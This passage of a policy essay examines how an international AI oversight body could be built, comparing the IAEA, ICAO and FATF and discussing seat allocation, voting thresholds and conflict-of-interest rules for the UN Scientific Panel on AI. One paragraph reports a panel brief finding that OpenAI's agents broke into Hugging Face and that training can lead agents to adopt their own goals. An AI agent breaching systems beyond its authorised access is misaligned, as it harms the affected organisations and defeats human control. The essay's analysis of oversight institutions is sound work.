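Those countries still bear the risks. At Bridgetown, the prime minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley, said that an AI laboratory should have to pay if its agent hacks a bank in her country, and that her government needs a way to switch off the AI it buys, Berliner Zeitung reported. She also complained that small states often have no say in rules that affect them. A body limited to countries that host developers would have little reason to put these issues on its agenda, since their own companies would have to pay.

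A wide membership also brings knowledge that the leading laboratories may lack. Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria, a member of the UN Panel, said that models perform markedly worse in African languages and Caribbean creoles. Safeguards could well be weaker in those languages too, so an evaluator who tests only in English may pass a model that gives dangerous help in another language. Evaluators would need speakers of that language to detect the failure.

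Developers who dislike the rules could also evade them by moving to a country that never joined. For now, the need for specialised chips, electricity and skilled staff limits where they can go. But running a finished model takes much less computing than training one, so a country could become a haven for misuse well before it could host a frontier developer. Good national rules give people some protection, but they cannot protect them from a model that someone runs abroad. Guterres overstated this problem when he opened the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, warning that a patchwork of incompatible rules "protects no one" (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*).

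States are also more likely to accept rules they helped to write. Roberts and colleagues report that some countries refused to ratify earlier Council of Europe conventions because they had not taken part in the drafting and thought the process lacked legitimacy. These countries pressed instead for a more representative process at the UN. A small club that hopes to expand may therefore put off new members if it has already finished its rules, even if the rules are sensible.

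Roberts and colleagues, however, point out that, legitimacy aside, an agreement between China, the European Union and the United States might be enough to reduce the main risks, because the capacity to build and regulate advanced AI is so concentrated. They also show that a universal agreement can have little effect. All 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted its recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, but by March 2023 fewer than a quarter had worked with the agency to put its policy tools into practice. Yet the three powers disagreed about what to do, so excluding everyone else would not by itself have produced a deal.

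Wider participation may also change less than its supporters hope. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, argues that the UN treats countries' exclusion from the AI economy as the problem, when the deeper problem is who controls that economy. A country can build its own data centres and still depend on Nvidia's chips, Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud services and OpenAI's models. McNeil's subject is economic power, but the point also applies to oversight. A small state with a seat in the assembly can ask why a model passed its tests, but the seat does not give it access to the model or the staff to repeat the tests.

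The case for admitting many states is strongest when the body discusses risks, shares incident reports or issues warnings, because an extra member adds little burden and may know something useful. The case is weaker when the body decides how to test a model. A state with a stake in the outcome has a claim to be heard, but if every such state had a veto, any of them could block a method that might embarrass it.

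### Where governments stand

The United States prefers to keep control of the forum. It voted against appointing the UN Panel's members, and Trump has said he would resist attempts to rein in what he calls "super intelligence", according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. He is willing to deal with China directly. Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* reported in September 2026 that the two governments had agreed to hold talks. They also announced a channel for AI incidents, with the next exchange due by November.

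A hotline between two governments is close to the example's club of the two largest states. It could cover most frontier development, and two governments can agree faster than 193. But a hotline carries only what each government chooses to tell the other, and neither has to let an independent expert check that information, so other countries would have to trust both.

China has also proposed a forum with a wider membership, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Its premier, Li Qiang, called for it in July 2025, and China suggested basing it in Shanghai. Joining might appeal to developing countries that feel shut out of Western groups, but cooperation on AI does not necessarily include oversight. Founders should ask whether the organisation could examine a Chinese developer, and who would publish the result.

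A year after Li's proposal, Guterres said in Shanghai that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or companies". UN News' *Guterres* reported that China is among more than 20 countries that have nominated centres for a UN-supported network to build AI skills. China evidently sees some value in the UN's work, though joining a training network commits it to much less than accepting inspections would. Berliner Zeitung notes that neither China nor the United States backed earlier central safety initiatives.

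Several forums with overlapping tasks would let powerful states choose the one that suits them. Koremenos and colleagues describe this happening with intellectual property. The World Intellectual Property Organization was the obvious forum, but the countries that produced most patents moved the issue to the WTO, which offered better enforcement. Those countries wanted strong rules because they owned the patents. Governments that host AI developers may instead choose whichever forum examines their companies least.

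Britain wants to use the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States, China and the European Union. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the UN General Assembly in September that Britain would act as an "honest broker" and draw up "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI. LBC reports that this will be the main focus of Britain's G20 presidency. The G20 is a reasonable compromise on membership because it includes the three powers that Roberts and colleagues think matter most, but reluctant members can weaken a single set of standards. The G20 has already endorsed fairness as a principle for AI, and Roberts and colleagues observe that its members apply it in opposite ways, with the EU moving to ban facial recognition while China permitted technology that recognises people's ethnicity. Britain may get agreement on principles fairly easily and then find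 that members disagree about what those principles mean.

Norway and Finland's call began without the United States and China, and although it is open to all, it looks more like a club of strict states. Its supporters may contribute most by developing testing methods that larger states could adopt later. They have less chance of overseeing the main developers unless the governments that host those developers consent.

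Many developing countries want a universal forum, and the Global Dialogue is the closest they have to one. At its opening session, Guterres spoke of 193 nations taking part, but that is the UN's full membership, so he may have been counting the countries that could attend rather than those that did. He later said that 111 of the participating countries had never been part of a debate on AI before, so the Dialogue has clearly brought in new countries. Attendance alone doesn't show whether those countries influenced anything. A better test will be whether the second Dialogue takes up questions like Mottley's.

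Governments with testing expertise already have a much smaller group. Nine countries and the European Union founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024 to share methods and work towards common approaches to testing. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not a founding member, and Kenya was the only founder from Africa.

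The network shows that a small, friendly membership does not guarantee depth. Its members can compare methods without waiting for the rest of the world, but each institute still depends on what developers and their governments let it see. Britain and the United States were both founders, but Washington still blocked AISI's early access. LBC reports that Anthropic stopped British officials from reviewing Claude Mythos 5.1, and that the White House reversed its position after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Britain recovered its access because Washington would listen to its minister, and most members of a larger body would not have that influence.

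## Giving a wide membership a small working core

An oversight body can admit every state that wants to join and still leave most of its decisions to a few dozen of them. The full membership meets occasionally to set the general direction, and a small core does the work in between. The founders must decide how to choose the core. At the IAEA, the outgoing core names the most technically advanced states to the next one, and the full membership elects the rest. At the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the full membership elects everyone. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), made up mostly of large economies, decides for itself whom to admit.

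### The IAEA's Board of Governors

The IAEA has 182 member states, according to allAfrica's *Southern Africa* (2026). They all meet once a year in a General Conference, but a Board of Governors with 35 members takes most of the important decisions. Under the Statute of the IAEA, states join the Board in two ways:

1. At least sixty days before each year's conference, the outgoing Board designates the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy". If any of eight world regions has none of the ten, the Board adds the most advanced member from that region. This currently produces 13 members, who serve for a year and may be designated again.
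2. The General Conference elects 22 members for two-year terms, half of them each year. Twenty of these seats belong to particular regions, from five for Latin America to one for the Far East, and groups of regions share the other two. An elected member cannot stand again for the next term.

Each Board member has one vote, and a simple majority of those voting decides most questions. IAEA's *Rules and Procedures of the Board of Governors* require a two-thirds majority to set the size of the budget, appoint the Director General, reopen a decision within four months, or change the rules. If all 35 members vote, 12 can block a budget or a candidate. Electricity Forum's *IAEA fails to elect new head* reported that Yukiya Amano, the leading candidate to replace Mohamed ElBaradei as Director General, fell one vote short and that the Board had to reopen the contest.

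A resolution that criticises a state needs only a simple majority, and abstentions do not count. In June 2024, the Board adopted a resolution demanding that Iran explain traces of uranium at two undeclared sites (Kommersant, *МАГАТЭ выбрало 11 новых стран в Совет управляющих*, 2026). It passed with 20 votes, although Russia and China voted against it and 12 members abstained. But under the same rules, a simple majority can add any category of question to the two-thirds list, so a majority that wanted to protect a state could make future findings harder to adopt.

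Nobody has settled what "most advanced" means. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026), a history of the Board's composition, shows that the argument began before the agency existed. In 1956, Egypt said that countries claiming nuclear superiority should have to prove it. In 1988, a working group tested six formulas for sharing out seats and concluded that no single factor was enough. In the 1990s, an expert group largely agreed on the criteria for designation but could not agree on how to weight them.

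Without a formula, the outgoing Board has a lot of discretion, and many of its members are choosing themselves. In 1969 the United States described the designated seats as "11 de facto permanent members". Iran has complained since 2015 that a "self-perpetuating" group dominates a body on which most states can never sit. In reply, the United States defended the existing process for changing the Board, and the United Kingdom insisted that the Board was the agency's highest policy-making body. India's delegate warned in 1956 that a Board run by a few industrial countries would create "a colonial situation", but by 1969, after more than a decade in a designated seat, India welcomed the view that the most advanced states needed to take part directly and continuously.

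The Board has also proved very hard to enlarge. In 1999, the General Conference approved an amendment that would give the Board 43 seats, 18 designated and 25 elected. It takes effect only after two-thirds of all members accept it, and the number needed rises as states join the agency. Mayhew reports that by 2025, 68 states had accepted it and 120 were needed, up from 96 needed in 2007. On average, fewer than two states a year have accepted it. At that rate, the remaining acceptances would take more than 25 years, even if no more states joined.

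The amendment also requires the Board and the General Conference each to approve, by 90% of votes, a list that assigns every member to a region. The list has been too politically sensitive to take up, partly because Arab states objected to placing Israel in the Middle East and South Asia group. Regional groups decide which states to admit, and a state outside all of them cannot stand for election. Kazakhstan tried to join one for more than 30 years. Shortly before the 2025 conference, it announced that it would run for the Far East's seat anyway, against the Philippines, and the group admitted it after intensive negotiations. Twelve states still belong to no group. The founders of an AI body could avoid this problem fairly easily by assigning every member to a region in the founding text.

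### ICAO's Council and its audits

ICAO's 193 member states meet in an Assembly, normally every three years, and elect a Council of 36, whose seats are divided into three classes. In September 2025, the Assembly gave 10 seats to states "of chief importance in air transport", such as the United States, China and Brazil. It gave 12 to states that contribute most to facilities for international air navigation, including India, Nigeria and Singapore, and 14 to states that ensure geographic representation, including Belize, Mali and Poland. Turnover is highest in the third class. According to ICAO's *Council States 2025-2028*, four of the 14 states in that class had won re-election, compared with nine of the 12 in the second.

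Because the Assembly votes on every seat, even a major aviation power can lose its place. Russia lost its seat in the first class in 2022, after it invaded Ukraine. In 2025 it tried to return but received only 87 of the 93 votes it needed, according to The Herald's *Russia fails to win back UN aviation council seat in rebuke* (2025). Russia remains a member of ICAO, and the organisation's standards still apply to it.

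ICAO audits all its members, whether or not they sit on the Council. Its Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme, which began in 1999, examines how well a government supervises aviation and leaves the inspection of airlines to that government. An audit works as follows:

1. The state answers several hundred standard questions and submits evidence. The questions cover eight areas: legislation, organisation, licensing of personnel, aircraft operations, airworthiness, accident investigation, air navigation and aerodromes.
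2. Auditors, some of them experts on loan from other governments, check the answers, often by visiting the aviation authority.
3. They mark each applicable question satisfactory or unsatisfactory. The score is the percentage marked satisfactory, so a state that passes 420 of 600 questions scores 70%.
4. The state submits a plan to correct what the auditors found, and ICAO publishes the scores by area on its website.

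Every question counts equally in the score, so a state could do well overall and still have one dangerous gap. ICAO deals with such gaps separately, as "significant safety concerns". A concern arises when a state lets an airline or another operator use a licence or approval without meeting the minimum requirements, creating an immediate risk to international aviation. The state first has a short time to respond. If ICAO confirms the concern, it tells the other member states, and if the problem persists for about three months, it tells the public.

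ICAO cannot ground an airline, but foreign governments can bar it from their airspace. In early 2015, ICAO auditors found that Thailand had not properly checked airlines before certifying them. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights even before ICAO published its concern that June. Thailand then recertified its airlines, and ICAO lifted the concern in October 2017. The US aviation regulator, which had downgraded Thailand after its own assessment, did not restore the country's top rating until 2025. Powerful states evidently still rely on their own assessments, but international audits give smaller states information they could not have produced alone.

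The fixed questionnaire used to audit aviation authorities is probably the best existing model for auditing national AI regulators, because it leaves little room to favour anyone. But it relies on agreement about what a competent regulator does, which aviation authorities have had decades to reach. Nobody could yet write several hundred uncontroversial questions about supervising frontier AI, and a score based on a few vague ones would look more precise than it was.

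### The FATF's members, evaluations and lists

The G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to fight money laundering, and the FATF later took on the financing of terrorism. At the end of 2025 it had 40 members: 38 countries and territories, the European Commission and the Gulf Cooperation Council. The members write the standards, known as the 40 Recommendations, and decide by consensus. Nine regional bodies apply these standards to their own members, so the standards cover more than 200 jurisdictions. The regional bodies can speak at the FATF's meetings, but most of their members have no vote.

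The FATF and the regional bodies check compliance through mutual evaluation, in which officials from several governments examine another country. The officials read its laws, visit for about two weeks and interview regulators, police and banks. They then rate whether its laws meet each of the 40 Recommendations and how well its system achieves 11 practical outcomes, such as confiscating criminals' money. The outcome ratings matter because a country can pass a law and never use it. All members of the FATF or the regional body, including the evaluated country, discuss the draft before it becomes public.

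Countries with poor results get time to improve. If they do not, the FATF may put them on its grey list (officially "jurisdictions under increased monitoring") once they have committed to an action plan. They leave the list after they complete the plan and a visit confirms it. The most serious cases go on the black list, and the FATF asks all countries to apply extra checks to them and sometimes countermeasures. In October 2025, the black list contained North Korea, Iran and Myanmar.

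Julia Morse, a political scientist, found in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) that listed countries were more likely than others to make the financing of terrorism a crime in the way the FATF demands. She argues that banks and investors treat a listing as a sign of risk and become more reluctant to deal with the country, so its government changes the law to win them back. In an International Monetary Fund working paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduces capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. A listing can therefore be a severe punishment even though the FATF cannot fine anyone.

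This evidence is stronger on laws than on behaviour. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and J.C. Sharman posed as customers and emailed thousands of firms that set up companies for others. Tax havens had been under pressure for years, and firms there asked for proof of identity more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States. This suggests that pressure works and that the FATF's founders had put less of it on themselves.

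Critics have long objected that countries without a vote on the rules suffer most from the lists. When the FATF published its first list of uncooperative jurisdictions in June 2000, all 15 were non-members. Since then, Iceland, Turkey and South Africa have all spent time on the grey list while they were members, but no G7 country has. The FATF's 2016 evaluation of the United States gave it the lowest rating for identifying the true owners of companies. The United States stayed off the list because listing depends on a country's results as a whole. That may be a fair rule, but rich countries with large bureaucracies find it easier to satisfy.

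In response, the FATF points out that its members go through the same evaluations as everyone else and that the regional bodies take part in its work. In October 2024 it changed how it selects countries for the review that can lead to listing, giving priority to its own members, high-income countries and countries with financial sectors above $10 billion. It generally leaves out the poorest countries unless they pose a significant risk. It has also invited some non-members to attend as guests, starting with Senegal and the Cayman Islands. These changes should reduce the burden on poor countries, but guests do not vote, so the objection about who writes the rules largely stands.

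### How the three compare

| | IAEA | ICAO | FATF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is left out | Twelve members in no regional group, which cannot stand for election to the Board | At any time, 157 of 193 members, though all may stand for the Council | More than 160 jurisdictions with no vote of their own on the standards |
| Who can block | Just over a third of those voting, on the budget or the Director General; half on most other matters | Just over a third of the Council on new standards; half on most other matters | A small number of determined members, because decisions need consensus |
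| Who judges the powerful | The Board, on which they sit, using reports from the agency's staff | Auditors, with the same questions for every state | Officials from other governments, and then a meeting at which they are present |

A powerful state can keep a designated seat even when it becomes unpopular, but other members can express disapproval by voting it out of an elected one. Russia, for example, remains on the IAEA's Board, where the outgoing members designate the most advanced states, but it lost its elected seat at ICAO. The FATF suspended Russia in February 2023 but has not put it on the black list, despite Ukraine's repeated requests.

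Russia's staying was arguably good for nuclear inspections, because the agency has to deal with the states that hold the technology, including those that behave badly. But the same protection would make it hard to remove a state that joined an AI body mainly to obstruct it. ICAO's approach has the opposite risk, since a majority could vote out a state for reasons unrelated to aviation, and that state might then cooperate less.

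The FATF's consensus rule seems the least suitable for findings about AI. It works tolerably when the core consists of governments that broadly agree and most of the countries it criticizes are outside it. In AI, the most important developers are in countries that would have to be in the core, so the rule would let a government block a finding about its own companies.

### Seats for states that host frontier developers

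According to *International AI Institutions*, proposals for a new AI body have yet to settle several questions, including whether it should decide by consensus or simple majority. The answer depends on who sits in the core. The United States and China would almost certainly have to be included, and both would probably insist on seats that other states could not vote away, as on the IAEA's Board.

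Founders should avoid reserving these seats for the states "most advanced in AI", since the IAEA has failed for decades to agree on what its equivalent phrase means. Nuclear industries take so long to build that an outgoing Board can name much the same states every year without being badly wrong, but the leading AI companies could change within a couple of years. A narrower rule would give a seat to any state that has the headquarters of a company that has trained a frontier model in the past two years. The body's technical staff could apply the rule, and a state would lose its seat when it no longer qualified.

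Even this rule would cause disputes. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company, and a developer may train a model in a country where it has neither owners nor researchers. Headquarters is a reasonable test for allocating seats because it is easy to check. The rule for conflicts of interest should be broader and cover any government whose country is home to the developer's owners, main laboratory or training site.

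Following ICAO's second class, a further group of seats could go to states that contribute something the body needs. Britain could qualify through AISI's testing expertise, and the Netherlands because it makes machines that chip factories depend on. Taiwan manufactures most of the world's advanced chips but is not a member of the UN, so a body open only to UN members would exclude it. The FATF's regional body for Asia and the Pacific avoids this problem by admitting "jurisdictions" and calls Taiwan "Chinese Taipei". China might refuse the same arrangement for AI, so founders may have to choose between China and Taiwan.

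Suppose a council has 25 seats: six for host states, seven for contributors and 12 for regions. It considers a finding that a developer's safeguards failed, and the developer's home state may not vote. If the other 24 all vote, a simple majority is 13, so 12 votes can block the finding, and the five remaining host states would need seven allies. If findings required two-thirds, nine votes could block one, and the host states would need only four allies. The IAEA's division therefore makes sense for AI too. It requires two-thirds for the budget and for appointing the head of the organisation, which need wide support, and a simple majority for findings. The founding text should also forbid the council from adding findings to the decisions that need two-thirds.

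ICAO already bars Council members from voting on disputes to which they are a party, under Article 53 of its founding treaty, the Chicago Convention of 1944. A similar rule in an AI body would remove the most obvious way for a government to shield its own company, but governments could still trade favours. The United States might go easy on a Chinese developer this year if China did the same for an American one next year. The example's 12 regional members could outvote both, unless they depended on American or Chinese models, money or security guarantees.

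ICAO's audits offer better protection, because auditors score a state before its allies can vote on it. An AI body could likewise have its staff answer a fixed set of questions about each host state: whether its law requires testing before release, whether its regulator can delay a release, and whether the state passes on incident reports within the agreed time. The council would decide what to do about the answers but could not change them. Host states might accept this more readily than an open-ended judgement, since it would also protect their companies from a hostile majority.

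Voting rules don't help if the body can't get evidence. The US government did not need to win a vote to block AISI's early access. Founders could make a reserved seat conditional on access, so that a state that blocked evaluators would lose its vote until it let them back in. Host states would then lose something by refusing access, though probably less than they would lose by exposing a valuable secret.

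Public listing would also put more pressure on some countries than on others. Morse's explanation depends on the listed country needing foreign banks more than they need it. A small country that rents data centres to a foreign developer would be in that position and have good reason to fear a grey list for AI. The United States would not be in that position, because so many other countries depend on its models. Other members could still refuse to approve a specific American model for hospitals or public offices. The developer would then lose sales, but those members would not have to give up American AI altogether.

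## Appointing experts and officials, and managing conflicts of interest

Experts and officials produce the findings that a council votes on, whichever states sit on it. Anyone who controls their appointment or can dismiss them early can influence those findings without seeing a draft. The UN Panel is the most recent large example of how states choose experts on AI. The most instructive case of how states treat the head of an organisation comes from chemical weapons oversight.

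### How the UN chose its panel

States set out the procedure in the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), better known as resolution 79/325, which they adopted by consensus on 26 August 2025. The selection went as follows:

1. Guterres launched an open call with published criteria. It ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. Candidates had to disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that might affect their impartiality.
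2. Three UN bodies screened the applications: the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and Gill's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies.
3. Guterres drew up a list of 40 names. The resolution told him to look for outstanding expertise, an interdisciplinary perspective, and geographical and gender balance, with "due consideration" for candidates whom governments had nominated. He could include no more than two people of the same nationality or affiliation, and no UN employees.
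4. He announced the list on 4 February 2026, and the General Assembly appointed all 40 people eight days later.
5. The members began three-year terms, which end on 11 February 2029, as IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* reports. They serve in a personal capacity, without pay, and have to keep their disclosures up to date.

About one applicant in 65 won a place on the panel. Because anyone could apply, a government could not keep a critic off merely by refusing to nominate them. Oweke, who previously represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, recalls in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) that developing countries wanted governments to have more say in nominations, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence.

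The outcome gave the Secretary-General a lot of discretion. He had to publish his criteria, but the resolution did not require him to publish scores or explain why he had passed anyone over. Gill's office, which helped screen the applicants, also coordinates the panel's secretariat. The UN says the secretariat does not direct the scientific work, but members who hope for a second term may hesitate to disagree with an office that could help screen them again.

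Fixed terms protect the members better than the panel itself. The resolution lets the General Assembly decide whether the panel should continue when it reviews the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on digital cooperation, at the session that opens in September 2027. By then the members will have served little more than half their terms. All 40 terms also end on the same day, so a hostile majority could replace every member at once. Founders of a new body could avoid this by staggering the terms, as the IAEA does for elected seats on its Board.

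The limits on nationality and affiliation are easy to check but looser than they seem. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists only two people under the United States, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer. Six others have posts at American universities, including a Senegalese scientist and a Latvian scientist who are both at Princeton. Nationality is therefore a poor guide to who funds an expert's research. The affiliation limit is looser still, since it would permit a panel consisting entirely of employees of 20 companies, two from each.

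### The vote in February 2026

The United States asked for a recorded vote on the list. Only Paraguay joined it in voting against, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel an overreach and said her government would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence. According to the Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact*, she also criticised "the nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen the panel.

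The UN could have answered the complaint about transparency by publishing how it scored the shortlisted candidates. That would not have won over the United States, but other states may be persuaded by a determined opponent's reasonable arguments, so a founder should still fix the problems behind them.

Ukraine supported the panel but objected to one member, Andrei Neznamov. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* describes Ukraine's concern as a potential conflict of interest involving an expert Russia had nominated. Neznamov is a managing director at Sberbank, a state-controlled bank that develops its own AI models, and he chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics. Because the Assembly took a single vote on the whole list, Ukraine could not oppose him in the vote without withholding support from the other 39.

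Separate votes on each candidate would have allowed that, but they would also have let governments trade votes and remove scientists whose views they disliked. A better safeguard would be a short period between the announcement and the vote in which anyone could raise a conflict of interest and the people who screened the candidates would answer in writing. The screeners would need a rule that applied to every country. Yutaka Matsuo, another member, chairs an expert committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office. It would be reasonable to ask whether either man's government can dismiss or promote him, and whether he would have to assess policies he helped to write.

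### Why the best-qualified experts have conflicts

Most climate scientists work at universities or public institutes, but many of the leading experts in frontier AI work for developers, and companies also fund much of the academic research. A selection committee looking for someone who has tested a frontier model will therefore often find that the candidate has worked for a developer, advised one or received funding from one.

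Oweke points out that four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies. Joëlle Barral leads AI research at Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel is a research director at Meta, Girmaw Abebe Tadesse runs a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya, and Silvio Savarese is chief scientist at Salesforce. None of the 40 lists a post at OpenAI or Anthropic.

Such a job could bias someone either way. The United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced the panel's first thematic brief on 21 September. The brief examined how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. It found that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked and, more seriously, that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own. A rival's employee might benefit from the first finding, which embarrasses OpenAI, and lose from the second,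 which applies to much of the industry.

On the day the brief came out, a reporter asked about a former Anthropic employee's warning that AI could kill everyone. Barral replied that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. Ressa, the Filipino journalist who co-chairs the panel, also criticised all-or-nothing talk about AI risk at the event, though she has no post at a developer. Barral may well have given the same answer she would have given as a professor. But people who distrust Google will discount her opinion, and the panel must be able to show them how it handles her post there.

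An expert can also have a conflict without working for a developer. *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026) traces the public roles of Bengio, the other co-chair. He sits on the European Union's scientific panel on AI and on the advisory board of the Alignment Project, a research fund run by AISI. The fund awarded up to £697,756 to LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded, for a project he leads. The British government says the board has no role in choosing grants, and the grant goes to LawZero rather than to Bengio personally. A member of the House of Lords asked what interests the board's members had declared and what recusal arrangements applied, but the government's published answer addressed neither point.

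Kahl, a commentator, raises these as questions for the institutions and makes no allegation against Bengio. His main point is that each institution checks only its own decision, so nobody may have considered how the roles affect one another. If the UN Panel assesses AISI's work, for instance, the assessment could still be fair, but readers should know that AISI funds a project led by one of the co-chairs.

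### Exclusion, quotas, disclosure and recusal

The strictest option is to exclude anyone with a tie to a developer. Under an EU regulation, experts on the scientific panel for the AI Act should be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models (European Union, 2025). A strict rule makes sense because the panel advises a regulator that can fine companies. *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*, a submission by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, warns that developers will successfully challenge decisions if the panel is not objectively impartial, and cites a pharmaceuticals case in which this happened.

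ICCL also argues that officials cannot "actively manage" conflicts, because AI companies have spent years funding think tanks and academics to influence regulators indirectly. If so, banning the companies' employees will leave much of that influence in place, but banning everyone who has taken their grants might produce a panel with very little experience of frontier models. If the founders of an oversight body choose to exclude people with conflicts, they have to decide how far back to look and whether to count shares, grants, free computing and a spouse's job.

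A quota allows some experts with conflicts of interest but limits their number. In May 2025, before the resolution, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* recommended a main committee of experts without direct ties to industry or government. Each working group could include up to three specialists with industry ties. Companies would otherwise give their views through an advisory council, and a second council would represent civil society. According to the initiative's longer *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), the industry council would include large and small developers as well as firms that use AI.

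This design keeps expertise available without giving companies control of the main committee. But limiting the number of company employees in a working group does not limit their influence to the same degree. If only three of a group's ten members have ever trained a large model, and all three work for AI companies, the other seven may defer to them on the questions where those companies have most at stake.

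Disclosure keeps the most expertise because it excludes nobody, but it can backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were high. When they had to disclose this, they inflated their advice even more, and the people they advised did not discount it enough. A scientific panel, whose members can challenge one another, is very different from a laboratory game with coins, but the result is still a good reason not to rely on disclosure alone.

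Recusal means that an expert stays on the panel but takes no part in matters that affect their interests. It works better in large groups. If the four technology employees on the UN Panel withdrew from a discussion, 36 members would remain. But suppose an evaluation body has only six people who can test whether a model helps to make biological weapons, and four of them used to work for the model's developer. Recusal would leave two people to do the work, and nobody to check it if they disagreed. A body that tests models should therefore recruit more specialists than it needs for any one test, or arrange to borrow some from national institutes.

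The right combination of conflict-of-interest rules depends on what the body does. A panel that reviews published studies can include a few AI company employees if it publishes their interests and keeps them from drafting passages about their employers. A body whose findings could keep a model off the market should exclude current employees and shareholders of AI companies from membership, but ask them for evidence. Evaluators also need rules about future employment, such as a ban on negotiating a job with a company while testing its model.

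### How three other bodies handle declarations

*The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) compares the UN Panel with three scientific bodies that have handled conflicts of interest for much longer. The bodies differ most in who can read an expert's declaration of interests.

| Body | Who can read a declaration | What happens to an expert with a conflict |
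|---|---|---|
| European Medicines Agency | Anyone, through a searchable database | The agency bars current employees of drug companies and restricts others, some of whom may only give evidence as expert witnesses |
| World Health Organization (WHO) | WHO staff, who disclose relevant interests at meetings and in reports | Staff may allow the expert to take part, exclude them from some discussions or exclude them entirely |
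| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | A standing committee, in confidence | The expert must resolve the conflict or step down, with rare exceptions that the IPCC makes public |
| UN Panel | UN officials, who assess declarations before nomination | The expert and the UN agree on measures such as recusal where necessary, according to Kahl |

An oversight body could use developers' engineers much as the medicines agency uses expert witnesses. An engineer who built a model's safeguards could explain them and answer questions, then leave before the evaluators discuss their conclusions. The evaluators would get the information without giving the engineer a say in the finding.

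The IPCC's exception for conflicts of interest might also suit an AI body. The IPCC can keep an author who has a conflict if that person's contribution is unique and the conflict is manageable, but it has to publish the conflict and its reasons for keeping the author. An AI body could do the same when only one or two people in the world understand a method. It would need to limit how often it did so, because frontier AI could otherwise have so many "unique" contributors that exceptions became routine.

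The IPCC's policy also distinguishes conflicts of interest from bias. An expert who sincerely holds a strong view and gains nothing from it has a bias, which the IPCC tries to balance by choosing authors with a range of views. This distinction helps with one of Tucker and colleagues' complaints about the UN Panel's preliminary report, which they think gave catastrophic risk too much space and the harms of existing systems too little. They note that this emphasis matches the research agendas of some prominent members, but they do not question those members' integrity. If they are right about the emphasis, the answer is a better balance of authors and a published method for choosing topics, because recusing people for their scientific opinions would leave nobody to write the report.

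### What the public can check

Tucker and colleagues' main criticism is that the panel has not published its members' individual declarations. They want it to publish them all, with a standing committee to assess conflicts and rules on when a member must withdraw. They stress that the missing declarations are not evidence of capture. Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, as the article discloses, so this is criticism from someone who wanted the panel to exist. (They also criticise how little the panel reveals about its donors.)

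Four days after the panel released its brief on OpenAI, the British news outlet Byline Times went further, alleging on 25 September that the panel has close ties to donors who financed the AI companies it has assessed (Ahmed, 2026, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*). This is one outlet's allegation, and its seriousness depends on the donors' current ties to the companies and the panel. An investor who still owns shares in a developer and also pays a panel member's salary has much more to gain from a mild finding than a foundation that gave the developer a grant ten years ago.

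The headline's claim that the UN acknowledged "conflicts" is equally ambiguous. The resolution requires members to disclose conflicts, so the UN would almost certainly have to acknowledge some if it ran the procedure properly. The procedure worked if officials knew about the ties beforehand and had agreed on recusals, but it failed if they learned about the ties from a journalist. Published declarations with dates would have let readers check which happened.

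Secrecy can harm experts even when they have done nothing wrong. During the 2009 influenza pandemic, the WHO withheld the names of the committee members who advised it on declaring an emergency. In 2010 the *BMJ*, a medical journal, and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that some experts who had written earlier WHO guidance on pandemics had taken money from companies that made flu drugs. An outside review in 2011 found no evidence of wrongdoing but criticised the WHO's secrecy about the committee's members. By then the suspicion had circulated for about a year. The InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest* warns that allegations can undermine a report no matter how competent the panel that wrote it.

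Members could reasonably object to publishing everything, since they are unpaid volunteers and some may not want their neighbours or governments to know what they own. A sensible compromise would be to publish the name of each employer, funder and company in which a member holds shares, with amounts in broad ranges, and to disclose family details only to a conflicts committee. The committee should also publish each decision to recuse someone, because readers can't learn from a list of interests whether anyone acted on it.

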